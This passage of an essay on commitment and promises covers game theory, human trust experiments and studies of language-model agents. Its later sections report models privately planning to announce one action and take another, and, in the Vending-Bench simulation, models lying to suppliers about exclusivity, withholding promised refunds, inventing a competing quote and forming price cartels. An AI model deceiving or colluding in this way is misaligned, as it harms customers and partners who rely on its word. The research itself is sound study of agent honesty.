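If they choose at the same time, the leader plays C, which is better for it whatever the follower does. The follower also plays C, and both get 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees the move, the follower copies it, so the leader plays S and gets 5.

Now suppose the follower sees the wrong move 1% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader will play S, it will treat any sighting of C as a mistake and play S anyway. But then the leader can get 6 by switching to C, so this is not an equilibrium. If the follower is certain that the leader will play C, it will ignore any sighting of S, and the leader has no reason to play S. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomizes is therefore the one where both play C, and the leader gets 4 again.

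Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) pointed out in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that the result depends on ruling out randomization. They show that Bagwell's game always has another equilibrium close to the first-mover outcome when the noise is small. In Turocy's version, the leader plays S 99% of the time in this equilibrium. When the follower sees C, the observation is then equally likely to be right or wrong, so the follower can't dismiss it as a mistake. The leader's average payoff is about 4.99, almost as much as with perfect visibility.

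*The Fragility of Commitment* reports a similar loss of advantage when the follower has to pay even a small amount to see the leader's move, and finds that the advantage returns if the players are not perfectly rational. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, think that such results will rarely apply outside the theory, because they require a follower so sure of what the leader will do that it learns nothing by looking, and real followers usually have some doubt about the leader's preferences or good sense. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* supports the critics with an experiment on four versions of a game like Bagwell's, with signals of varying quality, in which experienced players did not behave as he predicted.

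Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer also examine a leader who doesn't know whether the follower can see its move. In their example, the leader gets 7 from committing successfully and 6 from the ordinary simultaneous outcome. An equilibrium in which the leader always commits exists only if the follower can see the move at least three-quarters of the time. An agent that publishes a binding move has a similar problem if it can't tell whether the other agent will read it. Cryptography helps where the message is the move, because a reader who checks an opened commitment has practically no chance of mistaking one word for another. But if Alice is in a real car, reading her word correctly doesn't tell Bob which way she will steer.

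### What cryptography can add on its own

The promise in the trust game was a message that both players read. Cryptography can do more when it gives each player information that the other lacks. Hubáček and Yeo's *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts* uses another version of chicken, in which both drivers get 6 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither swerves, they crash and both get 0.

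Suppose a trusted mediator picks one of three plans at random: both swerve, only Alice swerves, or only Bob swerves. The mediator tells each driver privately what to do. A driver told to go straight knows that the other has been told to swerve, so going straight earns 7 and swerving would earn 6. A driver told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to have been told to swerve or go straight, so swerving earns 4 on average and going straight would earn 3.5. Both therefore follow their instructions, although nobody would punish them for doing otherwise. Each averages 5, compared with about 4.67 if they randomize independently. Game theorists call this arrangement a correlated equilibrium.

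According to Hubáček and Yeo, the cryptographers Dodis, Halevi and Rabin showed in 2000 how two players can do without the mediator. The players exchange encrypted messages to jointly draw a plan, and each learns only their own part of it. The method assumes that neither player has enough computing power to break the encryption. This is the best case for cryptography without enforcement, because it can make both players better off with no stake or court.

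But this method works only for plans that the players want to follow once they have their instructions. Both drivers would like to swerve every time and get 6 each, but a driver who is sure that the other will swerve goes straight and gets 7. With private instructions alone, the most they can each average is 5.25. In the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is the dominant action, the method does not change the outcome.

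### Adding a smart contract

In 2026 Hubáček and Yeo added a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out under published rules. The contract lets both drivers swerve every time. Each driver first pays a deposit into the contract, which then shows both drivers a plan. After playing, each reports to the contract whether the other followed the plan. The contract returns a driver's deposit if the other driver's report is favorable and destroys it if the report is unfavorable.

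If the plan is for both drivers to swerve, a driver who goes straight instead raises their payoff by 1, to 7. In Hubáček and Yeo's example, that driver loses a deposit of 10 and ends up with 7 − 10 = −3. The paper's general formula gives a deposit of 2, and any deposit above 1 would be enough if the other driver reports honestly. Without the deposits, the messages and the public plan would achieve nothing, so this is no longer cheap talk.

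The contract relies entirely on the drivers' reports because it has no other record of what happened on the road. Each driver's report affects only the other's deposit, so a driver neither gains nor loses by reporting honestly. Hubáček and Yeo rejected the simpler rule of destroying both deposits after a complaint, because the victim would then keep quiet to save its own. Under their rule, a driver who has gone straight could still offer the other driver half a unit for a favorable report and finish with 6.5, though the other driver might hold out for more. The bet made by Schelling's house buyer had the same weakness, because somebody could release him from it for a small sum.

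Control over the other party's deposit also makes extortion possible. Alice could threaten to destroy Bob's 10 unless he pays her 4. The threat alone gives him little reason to pay, since she could take the 4 and destroy his deposit anyway. But she can make the threat believable by locking more than 4 of her own money in a second contract. She gets that money back only if she releases Bob's deposit after he pays or destroys it after he refuses.

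Hubáček and Yeo argue that their arrangement is safe from this kind of extortion if every plan gives both players the same payoff. A victim with as much money as the extortioner can respond with a contract of its own and demand its money back. Hubáček and Yeo also assume that the players' identities are known and that a court can penalize extortion. They do not think software could replace the court, because an extortion contract runs exactly as written and can look like an ordinary financial contract, so someone has to judge what its owner intended.

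## People who keep promises nobody enforces

Making a promise changes many people's payoffs as trustees, contrary to the assumption in the earlier argument about the trust game. Experimenters have repeatedly found that people who can make promises cooperate more than people who can't, even when nobody can enforce the promise and the players will never meet again. These results are the best evidence against the claim that a promise needs a stake, a program or a court to back it.

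### Handwritten promises

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) had anonymous students play a trust game once. If the investor declines, each player gets $5. If she invests, the trustee can keep $14 and leave her with nothing, or he can roll a die. If he rolls, he gets $10 and she gets $12, unless the die shows a one, in which case she gets nothing. An investor who ends up with nothing can't tell whether the trustee kept the $14 or rolled a one. Economists call this hidden action, as when an employer can't observe an employee's effort.

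In some sessions the trustee could first write the investor a note saying anything. In others the investor wrote the note, or nobody did. Charness and Dufwenberg also ran a version that paid each player $7 if the investor declined, which made trusting less attractive.

| Payoff from declining | Who could write | Investor invests | Trustee rolls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | nobody | 56% | 44% | 20% |
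| $5 | trustee | 74% | 67% | 50% |
| $5 | investor | 67% | 39% | 26% |
| $7 | nobody | 23% | 25% | 8% |
| $7 | trustee | 47% | 49% | 31% |

Notes from trustees raised cooperation substantially in both versions, while notes from investors had no significant effect. Neither kind of note would have made a difference if the players had been purely selfish.

Of the 91 trustees who could write, 48 made a promise or stated an intention to roll. Of those 48, 38 rolled (79%), compared with 14 of the 43 who wrote something else or nothing (33%). Part of that gap may exist because trustees who already meant to roll were more likely to promise it. The table avoids this problem because it compares everyone who could write with everyone who couldn't.

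Believing a promise also made financial sense. In the $5 version without notes, investing was worth about $4.40 on average, less than the $5 from declining. Investing after a promise was worth $7.50.

The wording seems to matter a great deal, though. In a follow-up study, *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) let trustees send only a ready-made promise or no message. People then behaved much as they had when nobody could send anything. Bracht and Feltovich found the same result with trustees who also had to choose from a fixed menu. An AI agent's signed "I will share" looks more like the ready-made promise than a handwritten note, so the evidence that people keep promises is weakest for the kind most similar to a sealed promise.

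### Guilt, or a preference for keeping one's word

Charness and Dufwenberg explain their 2006 results by *guilt aversion*, a dislike of letting others down relative to what they expected. Suppose the trustee thinks that the investor puts the chance of his rolling at τ. Rolling is worth $10 to her on average, so he thinks she expects 10τ dollars. If he keeps the $14, he disappoints her by that amount and feels guilt worth 10γτ dollars to him, where γ is his sensitivity to guilt. He rolls if

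14 − 10γτ < 10

which means that γτ has to be above 0.4. Take a trustee with γ = 0.6. If he thinks she puts the chance at 0.5, his guilt would be worth $3, and he keeps the money. If a promise raises her expectation to 0.8, his guilt would be worth $4.80, and he rolls. The promise works here only because it raises the expectation that he would disappoint.

To test this, Charness and Dufwenberg asked trustees, after they had chosen, to guess what investors expected, and paid them for accuracy. In every treatment, trustees who rolled guessed higher than those who kept the money. In the $5 version with notes from trustees, the average guesses were 73% and 45%. The correlation fits guilt aversion, but the choice could also have shaped the guess. A trustee who decides to roll may assume that most others do the same and that investors know it. Charness and Dufwenberg acknowledge that their design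 can't rule this out.

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the promise from the expectation. Pairs of students in Jena exchanged short messages, knowing that one of them would then be chosen at random as the decider. The decider had the same two options as the trustee, but in euros. Participants promised to roll 79% of the time. Half of the deciders then got a new recipient. These deciders knew about the switch and could read what the new recipient's earlier partner had promised, but recipients didn't know whether a switch had happened. A recipient who had received a promise would therefore expect about the same with or without a switch, and the decider could work this out.

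If people keep promises only to avoid disappointing someone, another person's promise should count as much as their own. It didn't:

| Deciders who had promised to roll, now facing | Their estimate of what the recipient expected (0 to 1) | Rolled |
|---|---|---|
| the person they had promised | 0.80 | 73% |
| a stranger who had a promise from someone else | 0.76 | 54% |
| a stranger who had no promise | 0.62 | 52% |

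The first two groups thought that recipients expected nearly the same thing, yet they behaved quite differently. The last two differed clearly in what they thought recipients expected and behaved almost identically. Vanberg concludes that people have a preference for keeping their own word. One might suspect instead that deciders were kinder to someone they had chatted with. But those who had chatted without promising rolled only 52% of the time when they kept the same partner, so chatting alone doesn't seem to be the reason. (They may have been less cooperative people to begin with.)

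The basic effect has held up. In sessions without any switching, Vanberg found that communication raised the share who rolled from 51% to 74%. Other researchers repeated the original Charness and Dufwenberg game double-blind, to test whether people kept promises to look good to an outsider, and their results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones. The explanation is less settled. The *Broken Promises* experiment mainly supported guilt aversion, and in Vanberg's own regressions, what deciders thought the recipient expected still predicted their choices. Both motives may be at work.

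People may feel little obligation to keep a promise that someone else made. In Vanberg's experiment, participants who had to decide whether to keep a stranger's promise acted almost as if nobody had made it. If an AI agent promises a refund and a clerk or a second program has to pay it, the clerk or program may not treat the promise as binding, even if the agent made it sincerely.

### Talk and fines on a shared resource

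Hobbes wrote that covenants without the sword are but words. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested that view with groups sharing a resource such as a fishery or a grazing range. They compared talk alone, fines alone, and one discussion followed by the chance to fine each other. Ostrom (1998) later summarised this research in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*.

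In each round, every member of a group divided tokens between the shared resource and an outside option that returned a fixed five cents a token. Each member had a reason to put more into the resource than was good for the group. With 25 tokens each and no way to communicate, people overused the resource so heavily that their return from it was slightly below zero.

| With 25 tokens each | Share of the maximum return | After subtracting fees and fines |
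|---|---|---|
| no talk, no fines | −3% | – |
| discussion before every round | 62% | – |
| fines only | 39% | no gain |
| one discussion, then fines | 85% | 69% |

Members had to pay a fee of between 5 and 20 cents to fine someone. Many people paid it, though selfish players never would have, and some who had been fined retaliated against members they merely suspected of fining them. Fines alone therefore cost as much as they gained. Discussion worked much better than Hobbes would have expected, and a single discussion combined with fines worked best, even after subtracting the costs.

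Members could scold whoever broke an agreement, so these discussions were not quite pure cheap talk. The groups met face to face before each round and kept playing together. Members saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell who had broken an agreement, but they could see that somebody had. A remark such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to get people to keep to the agreement again. A scolding costs its target no money, but it is still a penalty of a sort, and someone who sends a single signed message to a stranger doesn't risk one.

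Ostrom also describes six experienced groups that could choose their own fines and investment levels. Four did so. They reached 93% of the maximum, and members broke the agreement 4% of the time. The two groups that made no agreement reached 56%, with a defection rate of 42%. Because the groups chose whether to make an agreement, the ones that did may already have been more cooperative.

A later experiment was even less favorable to punishment. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, found that letting people punish each other didn't increase cooperation or the yield from a shared resource, whether or not they could also talk. Non-binding talk was significantly more effective than punishment.

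In *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Balliet (2010) combined many such experiments and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation on average (*d* = 1.01), a large effect by the usual standards of psychology. The effect was larger for face-to-face discussion (1.21) than for written messages (0.46). AI agents that exchange text are in the weaker condition, and they may not share the motives that lead people to cooperate after communicating.

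### A commitment inside the agent

In the Charness and Dufwenberg game, a trustee gains $4 by breaking his promise. If breaking it would feel worse to him than giving up the $4, the promise is a strategic commitment in Schelling's sense. The penalty is his own bad feeling, so no third party has to impose it or could release him from it. If another trustee writes the same sentence but would feel nothing on breaking his word, his promise is only cheap talk.

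The size of this inner penalty matters, just as the size of a deposit does. Ostrom's groups broke their agreements 5% of the time when members had 10 tokens each, and 13% of the time when they had 25, which made breaking the agreement more tempting. A dislike of lying that outweighs $4 may not outweigh $4 million, and nobody can tell from the promise how strong the dislike is. Like the house buyer's bet, the dislike also gains the person nothing from the other side unless they know about it.

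Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by Agreement*, argues that being disposed to keep agreements can pay even when nobody enforces them. He compares people who always pursue their own gain with people who keep agreements with those they expect to do the same. If everyone could see everyone else's disposition, the second kind would do better, because others would make agreements with them. Gauthier assumes only that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their disposition better than by guessing, but not with certainty. Whether it pays to be trustworthy then depends on how common trustworthy people are, how often they recognise each other, and how often others deceive them.

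Frank (1988), in *Passions Within Reason*, argues that emotions can lead people to keep promises nobody enforces. Someone prone to guilt will pass up a chance to cheat even when he is sure he won't be caught. That costs him money at the time, but it makes him a valuable partner if others can tell he is honest. Frank thinks they sometimes can, because people have limited control over blushing, tone of voice and facial expression.

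Signs of honesty become less useful when dishonest people can fake them. In the earlier trust game, the investor needed at least a 40% chance that the trustee would share, and only 30% of trustees would. Suppose that 80% of these honest trustees show some sign of honesty, such as an open manner, and only 20% of the others do. Among trustees who show the sign, 63% are then honest, so she invests. But dishonest trustees gain by faking it. Once 60% of them can show the sign, only 36% of the trustees who show it are honest, so she turns everyone away, including the honest. Frank argues that a sign stays informative only while faking it is hard or takes a lot of resources. Even then, he expects some cheats to remain, because people stop taking the trouble to check when cheats are rare.

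Written words are easy to imitate, as the notes in the 2006 experiment show. In the $5 version, 24 trustees promised to roll and six broke the promise. Investors trusted all six, including one who had written "You have my word". They also trusted 16 of the 18 who kept their promise, including one who admitted "I have no way of assuring you that I will roll". The notes evidently didn't help investors tell who would keep a promise. Trusting a promise still paid, because three-quarters of the people who made one kept it. An investor dealing with an AI agent would need to know how often that kind of agent keeps its promises, which experiments on students can't show.

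## Language models that announced one action and took another

Researchers have begun to measure how often AI agents keep their promises. In the April 2026 study mentioned earlier, Shi and colleagues found that nine language models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. That study and a second one, published in July by most of the same team, used simple games with known payoffs, in which the models could make or break an announcement without penalty.

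### Announcements assigned to the model

The researchers in the April study wrote every announcement themselves, including the promises the models broke, so that each model would face the same situations. Each prompt contained the rules of a game for three to five players, what the model had "publicly announced", what the other players had announced, and an instruction to maximize the model's payout. The other players existed only in the prompt. The model then chose an action and gave a brief reason. The researchers asked five times and took the most common answer.

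Three of the six games gave the model two options, such as whether to volunteer for a task that somebody has to do. In the other three, it chose a number from 0 to 5. In one of these, three fishermen share a lake, which collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total, leaving everyone with nothing. Suppose the model has announced a catch of two and the others have announced four each. If all three do as they said, they catch ten and the lake collapses. If the model catches one fish instead and the others still catch four each, it breaks its announcement, but the lake survives and the model keeps its fish.

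Shi and colleagues call this a *win-win* deviation because the model gains and the group is no worse off. A *selfish* deviation benefits the model at the group's expense. An *altruistic* one benefits the group but not the model, as when the model catches nothing in the example, and a *sabotaging* one benefits neither. The models took an available win-win deviation 72.9% of the time, compared with 38.4% for selfish deviations, 27.7% for altruistic ones and 19.3% for sabotaging ones.

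Many of the broken announcements therefore hurt nobody, provided that the other players kept theirs. The classification assumes that they did, which matters in the volunteering game. In that game, a player gets 0 for volunteering, 1 for not volunteering when someone else does, and −5 if nobody volunteers. If two players have announced that they will volunteer, either can back out harmlessly as long as the other doesn't. If both back out because each expects the other to volunteer, and nobody else steps in, everyone gets −5.

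The models differed a good deal, both in how often they broke their announcements and in how often they mentioned them when they did:

| Model | Announcements broken, all games | Broken in the shared-pool game, five players | Breaks where the stated reason ignored the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.7% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 63.9% | 83% | 45% |
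| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.9% | 36% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.6% | 48% | 26% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.6% | 83% | 19% |
| GPT-5-nano | 55.5% | 51% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54.0% | 21% | 47% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.4% | 0% | 59% |

A useful baseline for these percentages is a player that ignores its own announcement and picks the best reply to everyone else's. Because the assigned announcements covered every option equally, this player would break half of them in the two-option games and five-sixths in the six-option games, or two-thirds overall. GPT-5-mini broke almost exactly two-thirds in every group size, so its results look like those of a model that had never seen the sentence about its own announcement.

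In the shared-pool game, each player has five tokens and does best to contribute none, so a player who ignored its announcement and contributed none would break it 83% of the time. Four models broke theirs 82% or 83% of the time. But Qwen3-30B always contributed what the prompt said it had announced, even though giving all five tokens in a group of five lowers a player's payoff by 3.5. An announcement can evidently affect what a model does even when nothing enforces it. This may have little to do with honesty, though, since a small model might just repeat a number from the prompt.

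Shi and colleagues also used another model, GPT-5.1, to rate how far the stated reasons for 20,428 breaks acknowledged the broken promise. About half of the reasons didn't mention the announcement. Only 16% used words like "lie" or "break promise" or included strategic reasoning about the break, such as that nobody would see the final choice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged its broken promises more openly than most models did. In one case it announced that it would catch no fish, then caught five, and its stated reason included the words "there's no enforcement mechanism for announcements in the rules".

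The researchers conclude that most promise-breaking looks more like seeking payoffs without reflection than deliberate deception. That seems plausible, but, as they partly acknowledge, a model asked for a brief reason may leave out something it took into account. The stated reasons can also be wrong. In another scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it had announced a catch of zero "to encourage others to catch more", but the researchers had chosen the announcement for it. In one of their examples from Qwen3-30B, the stated reason supports keeping the promise and catching nothing, but the recorded catch is five.

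Shi and colleagues argue that models that break announcements assigned to them would probably break their own too. That doesn't follow for people, who in Vanberg's experiment often kept their own promises but gave almost no weight to a stranger's. Testing whether language models keep their own promises requires an experiment that lets them make promises.

### Announcements the models wrote themselves

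The second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), put five agents at a time through ten rounds of the same six games. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan of what it intended to do and what it would tell the others. The agents then announced their intentions one after another, and finally chose their actions. After seeing what everyone had done, each agent gave the others a trust score from 1 to 5, which it saw again when planning the next round.

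The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick in 126 conditions. In 18 of these, all five agents ran the same model, and in the other 108 one or two agents ran a different model from the rest. Each condition had 20 trials. In the single-model groups, the agents broke this share of their announcements:

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
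| Splitting a restaurant bill | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| Going to a bar that may be crowded | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Fishing in a shared lake | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.2% |
| Volunteering | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Contributing to a shared pool | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Effort on a joint project | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

Every model was reliable in some games and unreliable in others. Claude Opus 4.6 kept 100% of its announcements in one game and 38% in another. Its average over six games would therefore be a poor guide to whether it would share with the investor in the earlier trust game, who needed the chance of sharing to be above 40%.

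Claude's perfect score came in the joint project, where the reward depends on the lowest effort anyone puts in. If the others put in 5, an agent does best to put in 5 too. Farrell and Rabin call a promise like "I will put in 5" self-committing, because self-interest is enough reason to keep it. But in splitting the bill or contributing to the pool, an agent that has said it will cooperate gains by not doing so.

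In the single-model groups, about four-fifths of broken announcements followed a private plan to announce one action and take another. Nearly all of GPT's breaches in the bill-splitting game and Llama's in the bar game were planned. In the volunteering game, however, only 4.5% of GPT's breaches were planned, and it mostly changed its plan after the others' announcements.

Shi and colleagues caution that a private plan is also text generated by the model and may not reveal what drives its choices. The prompt also had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. Still, the main objection to the April study does not apply to this one, because these agents wrote their own announcements and often wrote down beforehand that they would break them.

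### Llama's broken promises in the Diner's Dilemma

In a game called the Diner's Dilemma, Llama broke 98.4% of its announcements about what it would order, and everyone at the table was better off for it. Five diners split the bill equally, and each orders either an expensive dish, worth 10 to the diner and priced at 8, or a cheap one, worth 5 and priced at 2. Each diner is left with 3 if all five order the cheap dish, and with 2 if all five order the expensive one. But a diner who switches from cheap to expensive pays only a fifth of the extra cost, so switching leaves that diner 3.8 better off, whatever the others order.

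GPT agents announced "cheap" and ordered expensive, and all of them ended up with 2. Llama agents announced "expensive" and ordered cheap, and averaged 2.99. The two models broke their announcements at almost the same rate, although GPT behaved worse than it had announced and Llama behaved better.

It is unclear why Llama did this. Anyone who knew the pattern could have predicted a Llama agent's order by reversing its announcement, but the Llama agents don't seem to have learned to trust one another from this pattern. Their average trust score was 1.07 out of 5, close to the lowest possible, after many rounds in which all of them had ordered the dish that was better for the group.

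If the agents had signed these announcements, they would have had strong evidence of hundreds of breaches, but nobody would have needed compensation. Enforcing the announcements would have led to a worse outcome, because every diner would have had to order the expensive dish and each would have received a payoff of 2.

### Honest announcements of bad behavior

Broken announcements became rarer over the ten rounds in many groups, which might suggest that the agents were learning to keep their word. The payoffs show that this happened in only some of them:

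| Agents and game | Announcements broken, first round | Last round | Average payoff, first round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, restaurant bill | 100% | 21% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| GPT, shared pool | 97% | 5% | 5.12 | 5.03 |
| Claude, shared pool | 100% | 8% | 5.00 | 6.07 |
| Claude, shared lake | 95% | 41% | 0.00 | 1.34 |
| GPT, volunteering | 10% | 33% | −0.12 | −1.53 |

In the shared pool, each agent gets 5 if nobody contributes and 7.5 if everyone contributes everything. Claude's payoff rose as its announcements became more reliable, so it was also cooperating more. GPT stopped announcing contributions it wasn't going to make, but it contributed practically nothing, and its payoff fell to almost exactly 5.

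Claude did the same with the restaurant bill. Every agent broke its announcement in the first round, and only 6% did in the second. The average payoff still stayed at 2, because the agents kept ordering the expensive dish and were just more candid about it. An agent can keep its word by announcing what it already plans to do, but a listener who needs cooperation gains only if the agent changes its action. Candor still has some value, since someone told to expect a selfish choice can decline to deal.

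In the dining game, GPT's agents broke between 90% and 100% of their announcements in every round. In the volunteering game, they became less reliable over time, perhaps because they saw that others would volunteer and tried to leave it to them.

### When agents interpret announcements differently

Llama's habits worked well among other Llama agents but poorly in groups with other models. When one Llama agent shared the bill with four GPT agents and announced first, it averaged 0.82 a round and they averaged 2.37. With four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. These gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. They widened when Llama announced last, after hearing everyone else.

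Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to differences in how the models interpret announcements. They think Llama treats another agent's announcement as a commitment and adjusts to it, while GPT and Claude treat it as cheap talk. If the others announce "cheap" but order expensive dishes, Llama orders a cheap one and still pays a fifth of the bill.

That may partly explain Llama's losses. The average payoffs imply that Llama ordered the cheap dish about half the time with Claude and a little under a third of the time with GPT. But in the all-Llama groups, each agent heard the others announce "expensive" and ordered cheap anyway. Llama could have had similar losses if it generally tended to order cheap and did so less often when the others took advantage of it. Llama also broke its own announcements, 47% of them when it announced first among GPT agents and 55% when it announced first among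 Claude agents.

An agent can earn more than others without exploiting them. In the bar game, people who go enjoy themselves only if fewer than half the group turn up. A single Claude agent that announced first among four Llama agents averaged 7.40 a round by going to the empty bar, while they got about zero. Llama agents also got about zero when they played among themselves, because they nearly always stayed at home.

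In the restaurant game, however, the agent that relied on announcements would have done worse as a result, whichever explanation of Llama's behavior is right. A company that connects its purchasing agent to another firm's sales agent can't assume that "we will deliver on Friday" means the same thing to both agents.

### Refunds, exclusivity and truces

Small games with a printed payoff table leave out most of what an agent would do at work. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company, tests models in a longer simulation called Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the model starts with $500, negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers, and is scored on its final bank balance.

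Claude Opus 4.6, the same model as in the July study, finished its year with about $8,017. According to Andon Labs, quoted in Inc., the model lied "to suppliers about exclusivity" and to customers about refunds. In one case it offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then reconsidered. A summary by Claude World says the model listed "refund avoidance" among its successes in its own review of the year, because this had saved hundreds of dollars.

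The refund was an ordinary promise, and by breaking it the model kept money it owed the customer. The exclusivity claim was mainly a lie about what the model was already doing. Claude World says that the model told a supplier it was ordering more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", when it had also ordered from competitors. The model got a 40% discount and placed only one more order. Because the lie was mainly about its current conduct, a signed copy would have given the supplier good evidence of fraud.

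In July 2026, Andon Labs had three newer models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, run competing vending machines and let them email one another under human pseudonyms. The models soon began to agree on prices. Sol proposed a minimum price and then quickly sold below it, according to Vending Times (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that, across all the runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol broke two and Kimi broke one.

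The count of broken truces doesn't show how many truces each model made. A model that breaks 11 of 40 truces is more reliable than one that makes a single truce and breaks it. The truces were also agreements not to compete on price, which can be illegal, as Opus 5 noted at one point. Breaking one hurts the rival who believed it, but customers usually get a lower price. Refusing to pay a promised refund has no such benefit for anyone outside the business.

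These results are closer to commercial use than the restaurant bill, but Vending-Bench is a simulation that scores a model only on its bank balance. In both of their studies, Shi and colleagues also told the models to maximize their payoffs. A model might treat a false announcement in such a game much as people treat a bluff in poker, and be more careful with a real customer. The July paper warns against using its percentages to estimate deception in deployed systems.

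### Could training for honesty supply the missing penalty?

Many people seem to feel bad about breaking their word, and a developer could try to train something similar into a model. If the trained reluctance outweighed what the model would gain by breaking a promise, its promises would need no deposit or court to back them.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The company reports that it found none of the deceptive and power-seeking behavior in Claude Opus 4.8 that it had seen in three earlier Claude models, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than the earlier models had. The instruction to make money was the same, so something about the model must have changed.

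Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that deceptive negotiation returned in a later Claude model, which told a supplier that it had "a competing distributor quoting lower" when it had no such quote. TechFeed reports that Opus 5's developer, Anthropic, had announced that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among recent models, days before news of the broken truces. Both findings can be true, since a model may deceive rarely across a wide range of tests and still break agreements when competing for money.

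These results do not isolate the effect of honesty training, because successive Claude models differ in many ways. Opus 4.8 also did worse at running the business, as Andon Labs notes in its title. It may have deceived less because it had a stronger tendency to tell the truth, or because it pursued profit less effectively. A proper test would require training one of two identical copies of a model to keep its promises, then comparing the copies as the gain from breaking a promise grows.

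Shi and colleagues raise a further difficulty. If a model often breaks promises without mentioning them, training that penalizes explicit plans to deceive will miss many of the breaches. The July results suggest that rewarding a match between words and actions could also fail, by producing an agent like Claude in the Diner's Dilemma, which became much more honest without changing any of its orders. Training would have to reward keeping a cooperative promise when breaking it would benefit the agent. Even then, the agent might learn to avoid making promises, although the few it did make would be worth more.

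Even if a developer produced a model that kept its word when doing so put it at a considerable disadvantage, the other side would still have to know that it was dealing with that model. The vending agents knew that their rivals were AI systems, but pseudonyms hid which model ran each machine, so no agent could benefit from its model's good record. The owner could also replace the model after it made a promise but before the promise fell due.

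### No hash and no signature

The agents in both of Shi and colleagues' studies did not hash or sign their announcements. The results therefore directly concern only plain promises, and applying them to sealed ones requires an argument. In the July study, though, all five agents saw every announcement and every action, so they already knew who had promised what, and a signature would have given them no new evidence of it.

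The argument is weaker for language models than for the purely selfish players of game theory, because models respond to wording. In the text they learn from, signatures often appear alongside contracts, courts and penalties. A model told that it has signed a promise might keep it more often, even if breaking it had no consequences for the model. That effect would come from the model's training, so a message saying "signed" might work as well as a valid signature.

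Other experiments on communication between models don't settle this. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) compares pairs of agents that can exchange non-binding messages with pairs that can't. According to its title, the messages make play more stable, but stable play isn't necessarily cooperative, as when the GPT agents ordered expensive dishes for ten rounds.

Some prompts in *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tell a model that the other party has sent a message about what it intends to do, and others that the party has entered a binding agreement with significant penalties. These prompts can show how a model responds to someone else's commitment, but not whether it keeps its own. The one prompt that mentions signing also mentions a history of keeping contracts and an institution that enforces them, so it can't isolate the effect of the signature.

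A direct, inexpensive test would compare three groups of agents. The first would make plain promises, the second would hash and sign the same promises with keys the others could check, and the third would sign them and put down a deposit larger than what they could gain by breaking them. If the argument from the trust game applies to language models, the first two groups should behave alike and the third should keep its promises. If the second group kept more promises than the first, the researchers could replace its signatures with meaningless strings and see whether the difference disappeared.

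## Four cooperation mechanisms tested on language models

Tewolde and colleagues tested how language models behave when an agreement is backed by more than a promise. The models played a social dilemma, a game in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each player does better by defecting. The researchers then added a mechanism to the game, such as a contract that moves points between players, and measured how much more the models cooperated.

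The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons before answering and one that answers directly. They prompted every model to maximize its own points and ran every possible pairing.

Two of the four games were the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game described earlier. In the public goods game, each of three players either keeps a point or puts it into a pool. The pool grows by half and is split equally among all three, so a contributor gets back only half of its own point. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each pick a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. If a rival asks 5, asking 4 earns 6 instead of 5, and undercutting by 1 brings the same gain at each step down to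 2.

With no mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time, whether or not it reasoned first. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games, but perhaps not out of goodwill. In some cases it identified one action as better whatever the other player did, but still randomized its choice to "stay unpredictable".

### How each mechanism runs in the prisoner's dilemma

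As before, Alice and Bob get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

**Repeated play.** After each round, the same two models play again with probability 0.8, and each sees what both did in the last three rounds. If Bob defects, he gains 1 now, but Alice can defect in every later round, and he loses 1 each time she does. This threat is enough to deter him if the chance of another round is above one half.

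**Reputation.** The models change partners every round, and each sees its new partner's recent moves. If Bob defects against Alice, it is up to his next partner to punish him. Later partners may mistake that punishment for cheating, so in one version the models also see whom their partner was playing against in each of those moves and how that opponent had behaved before.

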